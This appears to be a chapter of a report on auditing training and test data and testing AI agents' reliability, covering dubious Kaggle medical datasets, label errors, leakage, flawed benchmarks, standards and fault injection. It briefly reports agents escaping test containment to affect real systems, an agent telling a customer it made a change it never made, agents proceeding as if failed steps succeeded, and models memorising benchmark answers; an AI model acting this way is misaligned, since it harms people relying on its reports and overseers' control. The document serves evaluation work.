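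Gibson and colleagues found that nobody can verify the data. They do not conclude that someone invented the patients, and the evidence does not prove it. The person who uploaded the stroke table had warned that its source was confidential and that the table was for teaching, not research.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies with prediction models based on the tables, the great majority on stroke. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that the research teams came from 32 countries and that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the studies' models. Developers had built another 11 into computer or phone tools, including two stroke risk calculators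 that were still online when The Medical Republic published its article.

The signs of clinical use deserve some caution. *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn research, describes claims in the articles themselves that a hospital in Indonesia would use one model, that another had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and that a third was being deployed in a local heart clinic. These claims do not establish how many patients the models affected, or whether any came to harm.

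Several articles did name a source for the stroke data, but the sources differed and included clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers and the health records of a consulting firm. Auditors therefore need to trace a stated source back to the people who collected the data, and a dataset's wide use is no substitute for that check. When Gibson and co-author Adrian Barnett, a statistician, raised concerns about one paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset. A later preprint defended the stroke table as widely adopted because more than 100 articles had used it, a figure taken from the study that had exposed the problem.

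Journals have retracted only a small share of the articles. *Scientific Reports* had retracted three by May 2026 because the authors could not show where the data came from or whether they were accurate. On 10 July, QUT put the total across all journals at seven. Kaggle kept both tables online. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to report provenance and that neither table broke its terms of service. The spokesperson also said that synthetic data are legitimate on Kaggle, but that these datasets are for benchmarking and development, not for use as primary evidence in medical research.

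Kaggle did remove a third dataset, photographs that researchers had used to train stroke detectors. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping, and others showed film stars. Barnett had told Kaggle that the set was "scientific nonsense", but the company removed it only after he matched four of the images to a dental journal and the journal complained about copyright, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

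Gibson and colleagues chose two popular tables that already lacked a clear origin, so their study cannot be used to estimate how common such tables are. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out. Other fields document their data better. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* reviewed 36 studies of AI for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and nearly all reported their data sources, dates and settings.

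### What each label measures

Records with a clear origin can still have the wrong label. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Care costs less for people who have trouble getting it than for equally sick people who get it easily. In the study's data, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

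The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so testing it against cost, its own label, would not have revealed a problem. The researchers found it by comparing the program's scores with a separate measure of health. At the score where the program automatically flagged patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients in the flagged group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

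The researchers then trained new versions on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second label is better but still imperfect, because it counts only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed.

An auditor can look for this kind of mismatch by writing down what the system should predict and what event creates the label, then asking in which cases the two would differ. For the maintenance assistant, "repair succeeded" might mean only that a technician closed the job ticket, so a temporary fix that failed a week later would count as a success.

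Labels can also be too broad. The Kaggle stroke table does not separate strokes caused by a blocked vessel from those caused by bleeding, even though clot-dissolving drugs can help in the first case and be dangerous in the second. The diabetes table likewise combines type 1 and type 2.

In some datasets the labels seem to have no basis. More than a dozen papers published since 2023 report AI models that predict blood type from fingerprints with high accuracy, using images from several Kaggle collections. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes how researchers in Australia traced the images, all of which appear to come from one original collection that contains no information on blood type.

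### Whether labellers agree

Many labels are human judgements, and a second expert may judge differently. Auditors measure this by having two people label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two readers examine the same 1,000 scans. Each calls 100 positive, but only 50 scans are in both sets.

| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: positive | 50 | 50 | 100 |
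| Reader A: negative | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The readers agree on 900 of the 1,000 scans, or 90%. Most of that agreement would occur by chance, because both readers call most scans negative. If each picked 10% of scans at random, they would still agree on $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

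$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These readers' agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect.

If developers train a model on reader A's labels alone, half of its positive examples are scans that another expert would call negative. The model will partly learn reader A's habits, and adding more scans labelled by reader A will not correct this. A third reader could settle the 100 disputed scans, which takes a tenth of the work of reading the whole set again. The developers could also keep both labels, so the model learns which scans are uncertain.

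Scoring has a similar problem. A model that reproduced reader B's judgement exactly would score 90% against reader A's labels but find only half of reader A's positives. A useless model that called every scan negative would also score 90%. A model that scored 97% would match reader A better than reader B does, but the test could not show whether it had learned more about the disease or just more about how reader A labels scans.

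One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common positives are. If each reader called 500 of the 1,000 scans positive, and 450 of those were the same scans, they would again agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. An auditor should therefore ask for the full table of counts as well as kappa. High agreement also doesn't make a label valid. Two clerks adding up the same medical bills would have a kappa close to 1, but the total would still be a poor measure of health need.

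### Coverage, gaps and duplicates

The auditor next compares the data with the operating envelope by listing the conditions in which the system will work, such as types of scanner, age groups and times of day, and counting the records for each. Even a large test set can have few records for an important condition. A set of 5,000 scans might include only 20 from portable machines. If the model gets all 20 right, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that it fails on less than 14% of portable scans, at 95% confidence. Combinations of conditions have even fewer records, and there may be no portable scans of children.

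Testers can collect extra cases from groups with too few cases in the data, then weight the results by how often each group occurs in real use. They first need to know which groups these are, and published studies often omit this information. In the sepsis review, only 16 of the 36 studies described how their training and evaluation data differed, and only one considered health inequalities between social groups.

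Coverage can be poor across a whole field when researchers reuse the same convenient data. According to *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, 71% of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained their models on one set of 768 records, all from Pima women in Arizona in the late 1980s. The article cites AUC losses of 0.06 to 0.11 when models trained on such narrow groups are used on wider populations. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Trials at new hospitals measure such losses directly.

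Auditors need to know why values are missing as well as how many are. Doctors tend to order a blood test when something worries them, so a blank can mean that a doctor thought the patient was well. A model may learn to rely on these blanks and then do badly at a hospital that tests everyone. Whole records can be missing too, such as those of patients who died before anyone could scan them. No check within the dataset will find those, but an auditor can compare the number of records with a count from a separate source, such as the admissions log.

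Researchers often handle such gaps badly. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* rated 89.9% of the studies it reviewed at high risk of bias in how they evaluated their models. The main causes were missing data, possible overfitting (a model memorising its training examples) and a lack of testing on outside data.

Duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is and give extra weight to the repeated cases. Identical rows are not always errors, since two people can share the same age, sex and rounded test results. Patient identifiers would show whether the rows describe the same person, but the public often can't see them.

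### Leakage between training and test sets

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training. The test then partly measures what the model has memorized, so the score overstates how well the model will do on new cases.

Duplicate records are the simplest way for test data to leak into the training set. Developers commonly put a random 80% of records in the training set and keep 20% for testing, so if a test record has one exact copy, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. Several scans of one patient can cause a similar problem, because the model can learn to recognise the patient. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a patient's records in the same set.

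Public datasets often lack the information developers need to separate training and test data consistently. *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of a 14-item checklist on ten public collections of medical images. Nine linked images to individual patients, but only three had standard partition keys, which assign each record to a fixed set, such as training or test. Without these keys, two teams may split the same data differently, and one team's training cases may end up in the other's test set.

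Leakage also happens when developers process the data before they split it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 had a stroke. To give the model more examples, the developers create 900 synthetic stroke patients by blending the records of real ones, so there are now as many patients with strokes as without. If they then set aside a random 20% for testing, that set will contain about 190 stroke patients, of whom about 180 are synthetic. Most of those are blends of patients whose records are also in the training set. Stroke patients also make up about half of the test set, compared with 5% of the original data.

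*Predicting stroke occurrence* (2025), a machine-learning project on an open stroke dataset, found more than nine published papers that had added synthetic cases before splitting the data. When the project split the data first and added synthetic cases only to the training set, measured performance fell. The diabetes article on the Pima data cites an audit in which similar errors raised AUC by up to 0.05, which can make the worse of two models look better.

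A separate dataset is a stronger test only if it doesn't overlap with the training data. A fingerprint model that trained on one of the Kaggle collections and passed a test on another might have been tested on prints it had trained on. Copies shared between the training and test sets could also let a model score highly on labels with no basis, since it would only have to reproduce each print's label from training.

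Leakage is harder to rule out for large language models because their developers train them on huge amounts of public text and code. Any published test may be in that data, along with its answers.

### When the test itself is wrong

Benchmarks for AI agents also contain labels, such as the expected final state of a database or a set of checks that a program must pass. If these labels are wrong, a test can fail an agent for doing the right thing.

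Rabanser and colleagues studied agent reliability using tau-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had already found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26 and compared them with scores on all 50.

Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy. Among the reliability measures, predictability changed most, especially calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task and correctly completes 45 out of 50. If the answer key wrongly fails 10 of those 45, the measured success rate is 70%. The agent then looks overconfident by 20 percentage points, although its confidence was exactly right, and a buyer might reject it because of a fault in the test.

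Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. This makes sense because a wrong answer key can cause the same correct behaviour to be marked as a failure on every run, and an agent that always fails a task counts as consistent. An error in a test set can therefore badly distort one measure and barely affect another.

SWE-bench Verified was prepared more carefully than most benchmarks. It contains 500 programming tasks, each based on a real fault in open-source software, and a model passes a task if its repair satisfies hidden tests. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that serious problems remained. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

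The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes that differed in some detail. One task's tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features that the instructions didn't request. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.

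OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and flawed tasks are likely to be more common among those, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed, and a model that could solve only the sound tasks would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

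Leakage, by contrast, pushed scores up. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorised. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or specific wording from the problem description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned an option that the tests required but the instructions left out, and roughly identified the later version of the software that included it.

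The two faults are worse together. A model that has seen the answer can supply details that the tests require but the task doesn't state, so flawed tasks reward exposure to the benchmark over skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test sets and filtering training data for canary strings, which are unique markers that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files. It also favours tasks that experts write privately. Private tests are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check the answer key, so an independent auditor needs access to it. Auditors should pay particular attention to tasks that a capable model keeps failing, because the task may be at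 fault, but they should also sample the passes, since a test can be too lenient.

### What laws and standards require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets quality criteria for the data used to train and test high-risk systems. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. Providers have to document where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what they did about bias and gaps.

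The article also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure and represent, which deals with the problem in Obermeyer's study. If the provider had stated that annual cost stood for health need, an assessor could at least have questioned it. But the article sets no numerical limits, such as a minimum kappa or a maximum share of duplicates, so providers and assessors still have to decide what is good enough for a particular use.

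The ISO/IEC 5259 series is a set of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 2 defines measures for characteristics such as completeness, balance and representativeness, and other parts cover how an organisation should manage and govern data quality. An organisation chooses the characteristics that matter for its use and sets its own targets. Following the standards is therefore evidence of an orderly process, but an assessor still has to judge whether the targets were strict enough.

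AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, links the data more directly to safety. In its data stage, developers use the model's safety requirements to specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. If a car must detect pedestrians at night, for example, the data must include enough night images, at enough distances, from cameras like those on the car. The developers then assemble separate datasets for development, internal testing and final verification, and keep the verification set away from the team that builds the model. They record how they produced each set, check it against the requirements and justify any shortfall in a written argument. Of the three approaches, AMLAS gives an auditor the clearest basis for saying that a dataset is too small or leaves something out.

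### What good data cannot prove

The Kaggle stroke table fails an audit because nobody can verify that it describes real patients. A model's accuracy on that table, however high, is therefore not evidence of how well it would work on real patients. Some of the models might still work, but their developers would have to show this with other data.

A successful audit only shows that the data are a sound basis for training or testing. A model trained on accurate records can still rely on the wrong features, for instance by using a hospital's mark in the corner of a scan to predict disease because that hospital treats sicker patients. If the test scans come from the same hospitals, the model will still score highly. Data can also go out of date after the audit.

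The rest of the system can fail even when the model is sound and the data is up to date. For example, correct dates on every document in the maintenance assistant's library don't help if the search software never reads those dates, and only a test of the complete system would reveal that problem.

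## Laboratory tests of complete systems: repeated runs and injected faults

A laboratory test of the maintenance assistant would run its search software, document library and language model together on queries whose correct outcome the testers know. Testers can repeat a query under identical conditions to see whether the answer changes. They can also deliberately break one of these components to see what reaches the technician.

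### Building the test environment

The test version should match the system in use as closely as possible, with the same model, prompts, memory, tools, permissions and safeguards. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration the organisation deploys. If testers give the maintenance assistant an empty memory, for example, they won't find errors caused by notes it carries over from earlier queries. A test with the safeguards switched off can show what the model might do without them, but not how often the deployed system would fail.

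Testers also need to keep the environment separate from live services, so that a mistaken order or refund has no real effect. Telling the agent to stay inside the test is not enough. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment or used an open network route and affected real systems.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test environment for agents that do office work such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. Each task begins with a known set of records, which the agent can change only through the tools provided. A second AI model plays the customer and gives details, such as a booking reference, only when the agent asks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains that every run gets fresh copies of the tools and records, which the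 software shuts down afterwards. Otherwise, a refund left over from one run could change the result of the next.

The agent must not be able to read the answers. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documents an adapted version and lists what stays hidden from the agent, including the customer's private details and the grading code. That version also reports infrastructure failures separately from failed tasks. Separate reporting makes sense when the test equipment breaks down, but testers should count a crash as a system failure if the part that crashed is also in the deployed system.

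Thinkingbox is simpler than a real office in some ways. Each of its five business areas has between 72 and 231 database rows, so a search for a customer is less likely to return several similar people than in a large company. The simulated customers are also cooperative and keep the same goal throughout.

### Grading the result and the steps

Microsoft gives the example of a customer who asks a travel-support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and tells the customer that it has added the request, but the field for the request is still empty. A grader who read only the conversation might pass this run. Thinkingbox compares the final records with the expected ones, and a run passes only if every check succeeds. The checks also cover unwanted changes, such as an edit to another customer's booking.

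Thinkingbox usually ignores the order in which an agent uses its tools, because requiring one sequence would fail an agent that reached the right result another way. But an agent can take a dangerous step and still reach the right result. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has given a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but someone who guessed a reference could change another person's booking the same way. Testers therefore need to check the final records and also check the steps for specific actions that the agent must take or must never take.

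Reading every step of thousands of runs takes people too long, so testers often use another AI model as the grader. AI graders also make mistakes. Li and colleagues had two AI models check whether 19,390 replies from simulated customers were grounded in the information set for the task. Two people then reviewed 120 of the replies. They usually agreed with the models when the models had judged a reply grounded, but much less often when the models had found a problem.

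False alarms matter most when real violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and the AI grader catches 90% of the violations but also flags 2% of the clean runs. In 1,000 runs, it will flag about 9 real violations and 20 false ones, so the testers will report a violation rate of nearly 3% instead of 1%. People should therefore review the flagged runs, along with a random sample of the others to estimate how many violations the grader missed.

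Thinkingbox limits the problem by using AI graders only for narrow questions, such as whether the reply tells the customer that the quiet room isn't guaranteed. Only 30 of its 507 tasks include such checks, and ordinary code compares the records.

### Measuring reliability over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and defined twelve measures for them. The table shows the main measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better.

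| Dimension | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome: does the agent get the same result each time? | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$ |
| Consistency | Resources: does each run cost about the same? | $\exp(-\overline{\text{CV}})$ |
| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept after a fault, a format change or a rewording | $\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}/\text{Acc}_0,\ 1)$ |
| Predictability | Calibration: does confidence match the success rate? | $1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\lvert\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\rvert$ |
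| Predictability | Brier score: how close is confidence to the result on each task? | $1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$ |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | $1-P(\text{violation})\times\text{average severity}$ |

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task $t$, out of $T$ tasks. CV is the standard deviation of the amount of a resource used divided by its mean, averaged over resources such as time and money. $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy under normal conditions. For each task, $c_i$ is the agent's stated confidence, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. To measure calibration, the researchers sort the $N$ results into groups with similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with its success rate. Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that broke a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5,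 would score 0.98 for safety.

Two further consistency measures compare the agent's steps across runs, one by the types of action and the other by their order. Another measure, discrimination, is how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that reported 70% confidence on every task and succeeded on 70% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone choose which answers to check.

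OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent did 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research, and the 26 customer-service tasks from tau-bench whose answer keys had no known errors. It did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also changed data formats, tested five rewordings of each task's instructions and, with a probability of 0.2, injected faults such as authentication errors. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence.

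Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the two years of model releases. It improved moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, and the computing resources they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

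Most agents coped with failing tools and changed formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. An agent might cope with a technical fault and then fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. The newest models broke fewer rules on tau-bench, where the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

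These results may slightly overstate the agents' reliability, because the researchers set models to their least random setting where they could, and agents in normal use may vary more. They also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one might give different results.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents both succeed on 80% of runs. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its success rate on each task, $\hat{p}_t$, is either 1 or 0. Both values make $(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$ equal to 1, so its outcome consistency is 1. The second agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. Over many runs, its success rate on each task approaches 0.8, so its outcome consistency approaches $(2\times0.8-1)^2=0.36$.

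| | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of five successes in five runs of a task | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs of a task | 80% | 99.97% |

The agents differ only when they repeat the same task. Each has a 33% chance of succeeding on every one of five different tasks picked at random from a large collection.

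The steady agent is usually easier to deploy safely, because testers can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person. The variable agent may be more useful if correct answers are easy to recognise dependably, since it can keep trying until it finds one. Trying again doesn't help if a wrong attempt has already done something that matters, such as sending someone a refund.

Testing with only a few runs per task makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, the variable agent would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because it would succeed on all five runs of some tasks by luck. In general, testing with $K$ runs raises the expected score by $4p(1-p)/K$ above its true value on a task where the agent's chance of success is $p$. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so testers should consider outcome consistency together with the success rate.

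### Results on newer models

Li and colleagues ran 14 models 20 times on each of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Some of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, are newer than any in Rabanser's study. The table combines figures from Microsoft with those from Li and colleagues.

| Model | Average success on one run | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs |
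|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average success rate, and the difference was within the margin of error. But Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 128 tasks, failed all 20 on 45, and had mixed results on the other 334. With a 65% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on only about one task in 5,000, so its results lie somewhere between those of the steady agent and the variable one.

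Newer models were not always better, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, below GPT-5.4. Results also depended heavily on the type of work. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of retail runs but only 50% of travel runs, so an average over all five areas would mislead a hotel chain that wanted an agent for bookings.

Most failures involved tools. In 80% of failed runs, on average, the main problem was that the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a search that found nothing. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the step had worked.

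This need not contradict Rabanser's finding that most agents cope with tool faults, because the two studies measured different things. The Thinkingbox percentages are shares of failed runs, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to fail after an error. They also include problems that an agent can cause itself, such as attempting a change before meeting the conditions for it. Repeating the same call won't fix that, though it may get past a timeout.

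### Whether high capability makes reliability testing redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They argue that reliability still needs attention even as models improve, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

The success rate an agent needs depends on how often it has to repeat the job. If its average success rate is $a$, the expected share of tasks on which it succeeds $k$ times in a row ranges from $a^k$, if every run has the same independent chance of success, to $a$, if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on any given task.

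| Average success rate | Runs in a row | Possible share of tasks with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 66.5% | 20 | 0.03% to 66.5% |
| 99% | 20 | 82% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 20 | 98% to 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% to 99.9% |

At Claude Opus 5's success rate, the average is a very poor guide to how often the agent can repeat a task. At a 99.9% success rate, consistency hardly matters over 20 runs but matters a great deal over 1,000. The objection therefore gets stronger as accuracy rises, but is weakest for systems that do the same critical job thousands of times.

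Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. A buyer can expect a better model to be somewhat more reliable, but would need repeated tests to measure by how much.

### Injecting faults

Some faults are too rare or unsafe to wait for in a live service, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, so testers cause them deliberately. Netflix engineers popularized chaos engineering, the practice of breaking working systems on purpose, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents.

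Testers have to decide what goes wrong and how long each fault lasts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses nine types of fault on 30 tasks. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear with a probability of 0.5 on each retry, so an agent that retries three times has an 87.5% chance of getting through. Faults such as a refused permission or a missing file never clear, so the agent must find another route or report that the data is unavailable. Every task has an alternative route, so when an agent fails to finish, testers can attribute this to poor recovery rather than an impossible task. They also run each task once without faults for comparison.

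AgentChaos, a tool that Gou Tan and colleagues presented in an August 2026 paper, injects faults into the replies that an agent receives from its language model. It can replace a reply with a server error or a timeout, empty it, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters or change its format. Each of these six faults can affect either the reply's text or its instructions to a tool. The fault can occur once, on the first three replies, on every reply, or at random on 30% of replies. These options combine into 48 configurations, and 17 special cases bring the total to 65.

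AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* reports tests of five agent systems with four models. It gives the average drop in success rate for four of the systems on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The table shows this drop in percentage points.

| Agent system | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 46.5 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 |
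| MAD (debate between agents) | 17.7 | 19.1 | 18.3 | 24.2 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 15.4 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 19.4 |
| EvoMAC (agents that revise their work in rounds) | 19.9 | 20.6 | 23.5 | 18.5 |

MapCoder lost the most with every model. It passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger, so a fault near the start can spoil all later work. The developers conclude that the systems rank in the same order with all four models, and that architecture determines robustness. Their figures support these conclusions only for MapCoder. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with the other three models it lost more than any system except MapCoder.

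The fifth system, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points, but it ran on a different and harder set of programming tasks, so its result is not comparable with the others. According to IntelligentDDS's code repository, *AgentChaos*, the researchers rebuilt all five systems on one software framework. The original versions might handle errors differently.

Faults that look like normal output did more damage than obvious ones. Agents typically retry after a server error, but may treat a truncated reply as complete. Truncation was the most harmful fault, and automatic diagnosis identified it only 4.3% of the time.

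*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern with faults in tools. Its five agent configurations passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.8 when the tool returned poor data. This may partly explain why the agents in Rabanser's study did so well, since timeouts and authentication errors are easy to notice.

Testers therefore need to include silent faults. In one example from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a data service ignores the last filter in a query but still reports success. An agent that asked for the number of unpaid orders from March might receive the number for the whole year. An automatic check that related counts are consistent can catch this fault, but it can't catch false counts that agree with each other.

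The researchers designed their check using six types of silent fault and wrote five more once the design was final. This is a good precaution because a safeguard may work only on the faults its designers had in mind. For the maintenance assistant, the most important silent fault to inject is a search that returns a superseded procedure with no error message.

### Measuring recovery

A resilience test should start with a written definition of acceptable recovery, because testers who define it after injecting the fault might choose a definition that suits the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this order, and also recommends running the same work without the fault as a control.

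Suppose testers break the maintenance assistant's search index at 10:00. An alarm goes off at 10:04, the assistant starts answering correctly again at 10:10, and it has worked through the waiting queries by 10:25.

| Measure | How testers calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the fault to the alarm | 4 minutes |
| Time until useful work resumes | From the fault to the first correct answer | 10 minutes |
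| Time to full recovery | From the fault until the backlog clears and speed returns to normal | 25 minutes |
| Share of performance kept | 72% success in the faulted run, divided by 90% in the control run | 0.8 |
| Successful rollback | Half-finished changes fully undone, divided by all half-finished changes | 18 of 20 |

Restarting the search program at 10:06 would not count as recovery, because technicians would still be waiting for answers. Including the backlog also matters, because a backlog of requests disrupted Waymo's service in San Francisco.

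The share of its performance that a system keeps can make a weak system look good. An agent whose success rate falls from 40% to 38% keeps 95% of its performance, while one that falls from 90% to 72% keeps only 80% but still succeeds almost twice as often. Testers should report both success rates along with the ratio.

Rollback means undoing the changes made by a task that failed partway. Testers can stop an agent mid-task, trigger the rollback, and compare the records with a copy made before the task began. The rollback succeeds only if every record matches. It cannot recall an email or undo a repair a technician has already made, so testers should also check whether the agent takes irreversible steps before it has confirmed the other steps.

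Staff need a quick alarm, but they also need to know what has gone wrong. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested whether AI models could identify faults from 275 records of agent runs, covering ten types of injected fault and some runs with none. The best model named the correct type in only 24.8% of cases. An organisation that plans to use AI to diagnose its agents' failures should test and time that step separately.

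One successful restart shows only that the system recovered once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises testers to repeat the fault and record each recovery in order, which would show whether recovery gets slower after several failures. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends running such experiments at least monthly, with written criteria for fallback, acceptable loss of performance and recovery time.

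### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Testers may choose to inject faults that seldom occur. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, instead based their mix of faults on real problem reports. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools, and used an AI model to classify the failures in them. Of the faults they then injected, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed outputs, and 10% were delays or missing replies. Most (91%) were permanent, meaning they would recur on every call until someone fixed them.

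The researchers ran 25 tasks in three agent frameworks with two open-weight models, three times each. Faults reduced the average task completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a 60% drop. The model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its score than the one with 20 billion. Counting only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of this drop, because 88% to 97% of the runs with faults still finished, compared with 95% to 100% of those without.

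In 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on, no fault occurred. Leaving out those runs raises the loss to 67%. In 17 of the 55, the agent never used a tool, but an AI grader still gave its answer at least 4 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Testers should therefore check the logs to confirm that the fault occurred and that the agent did the work.

The 60% loss is not a forecast of performance in service. People are more likely to report persistent, reproducible faults, so Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix of faults as a stress profile. Their data show how common each fault is among reported failures, but not how often it occurs per tool call. A permanent fault can also make a task impossible for any agent, so part of the loss may come from the missing tool rather than poor recovery.

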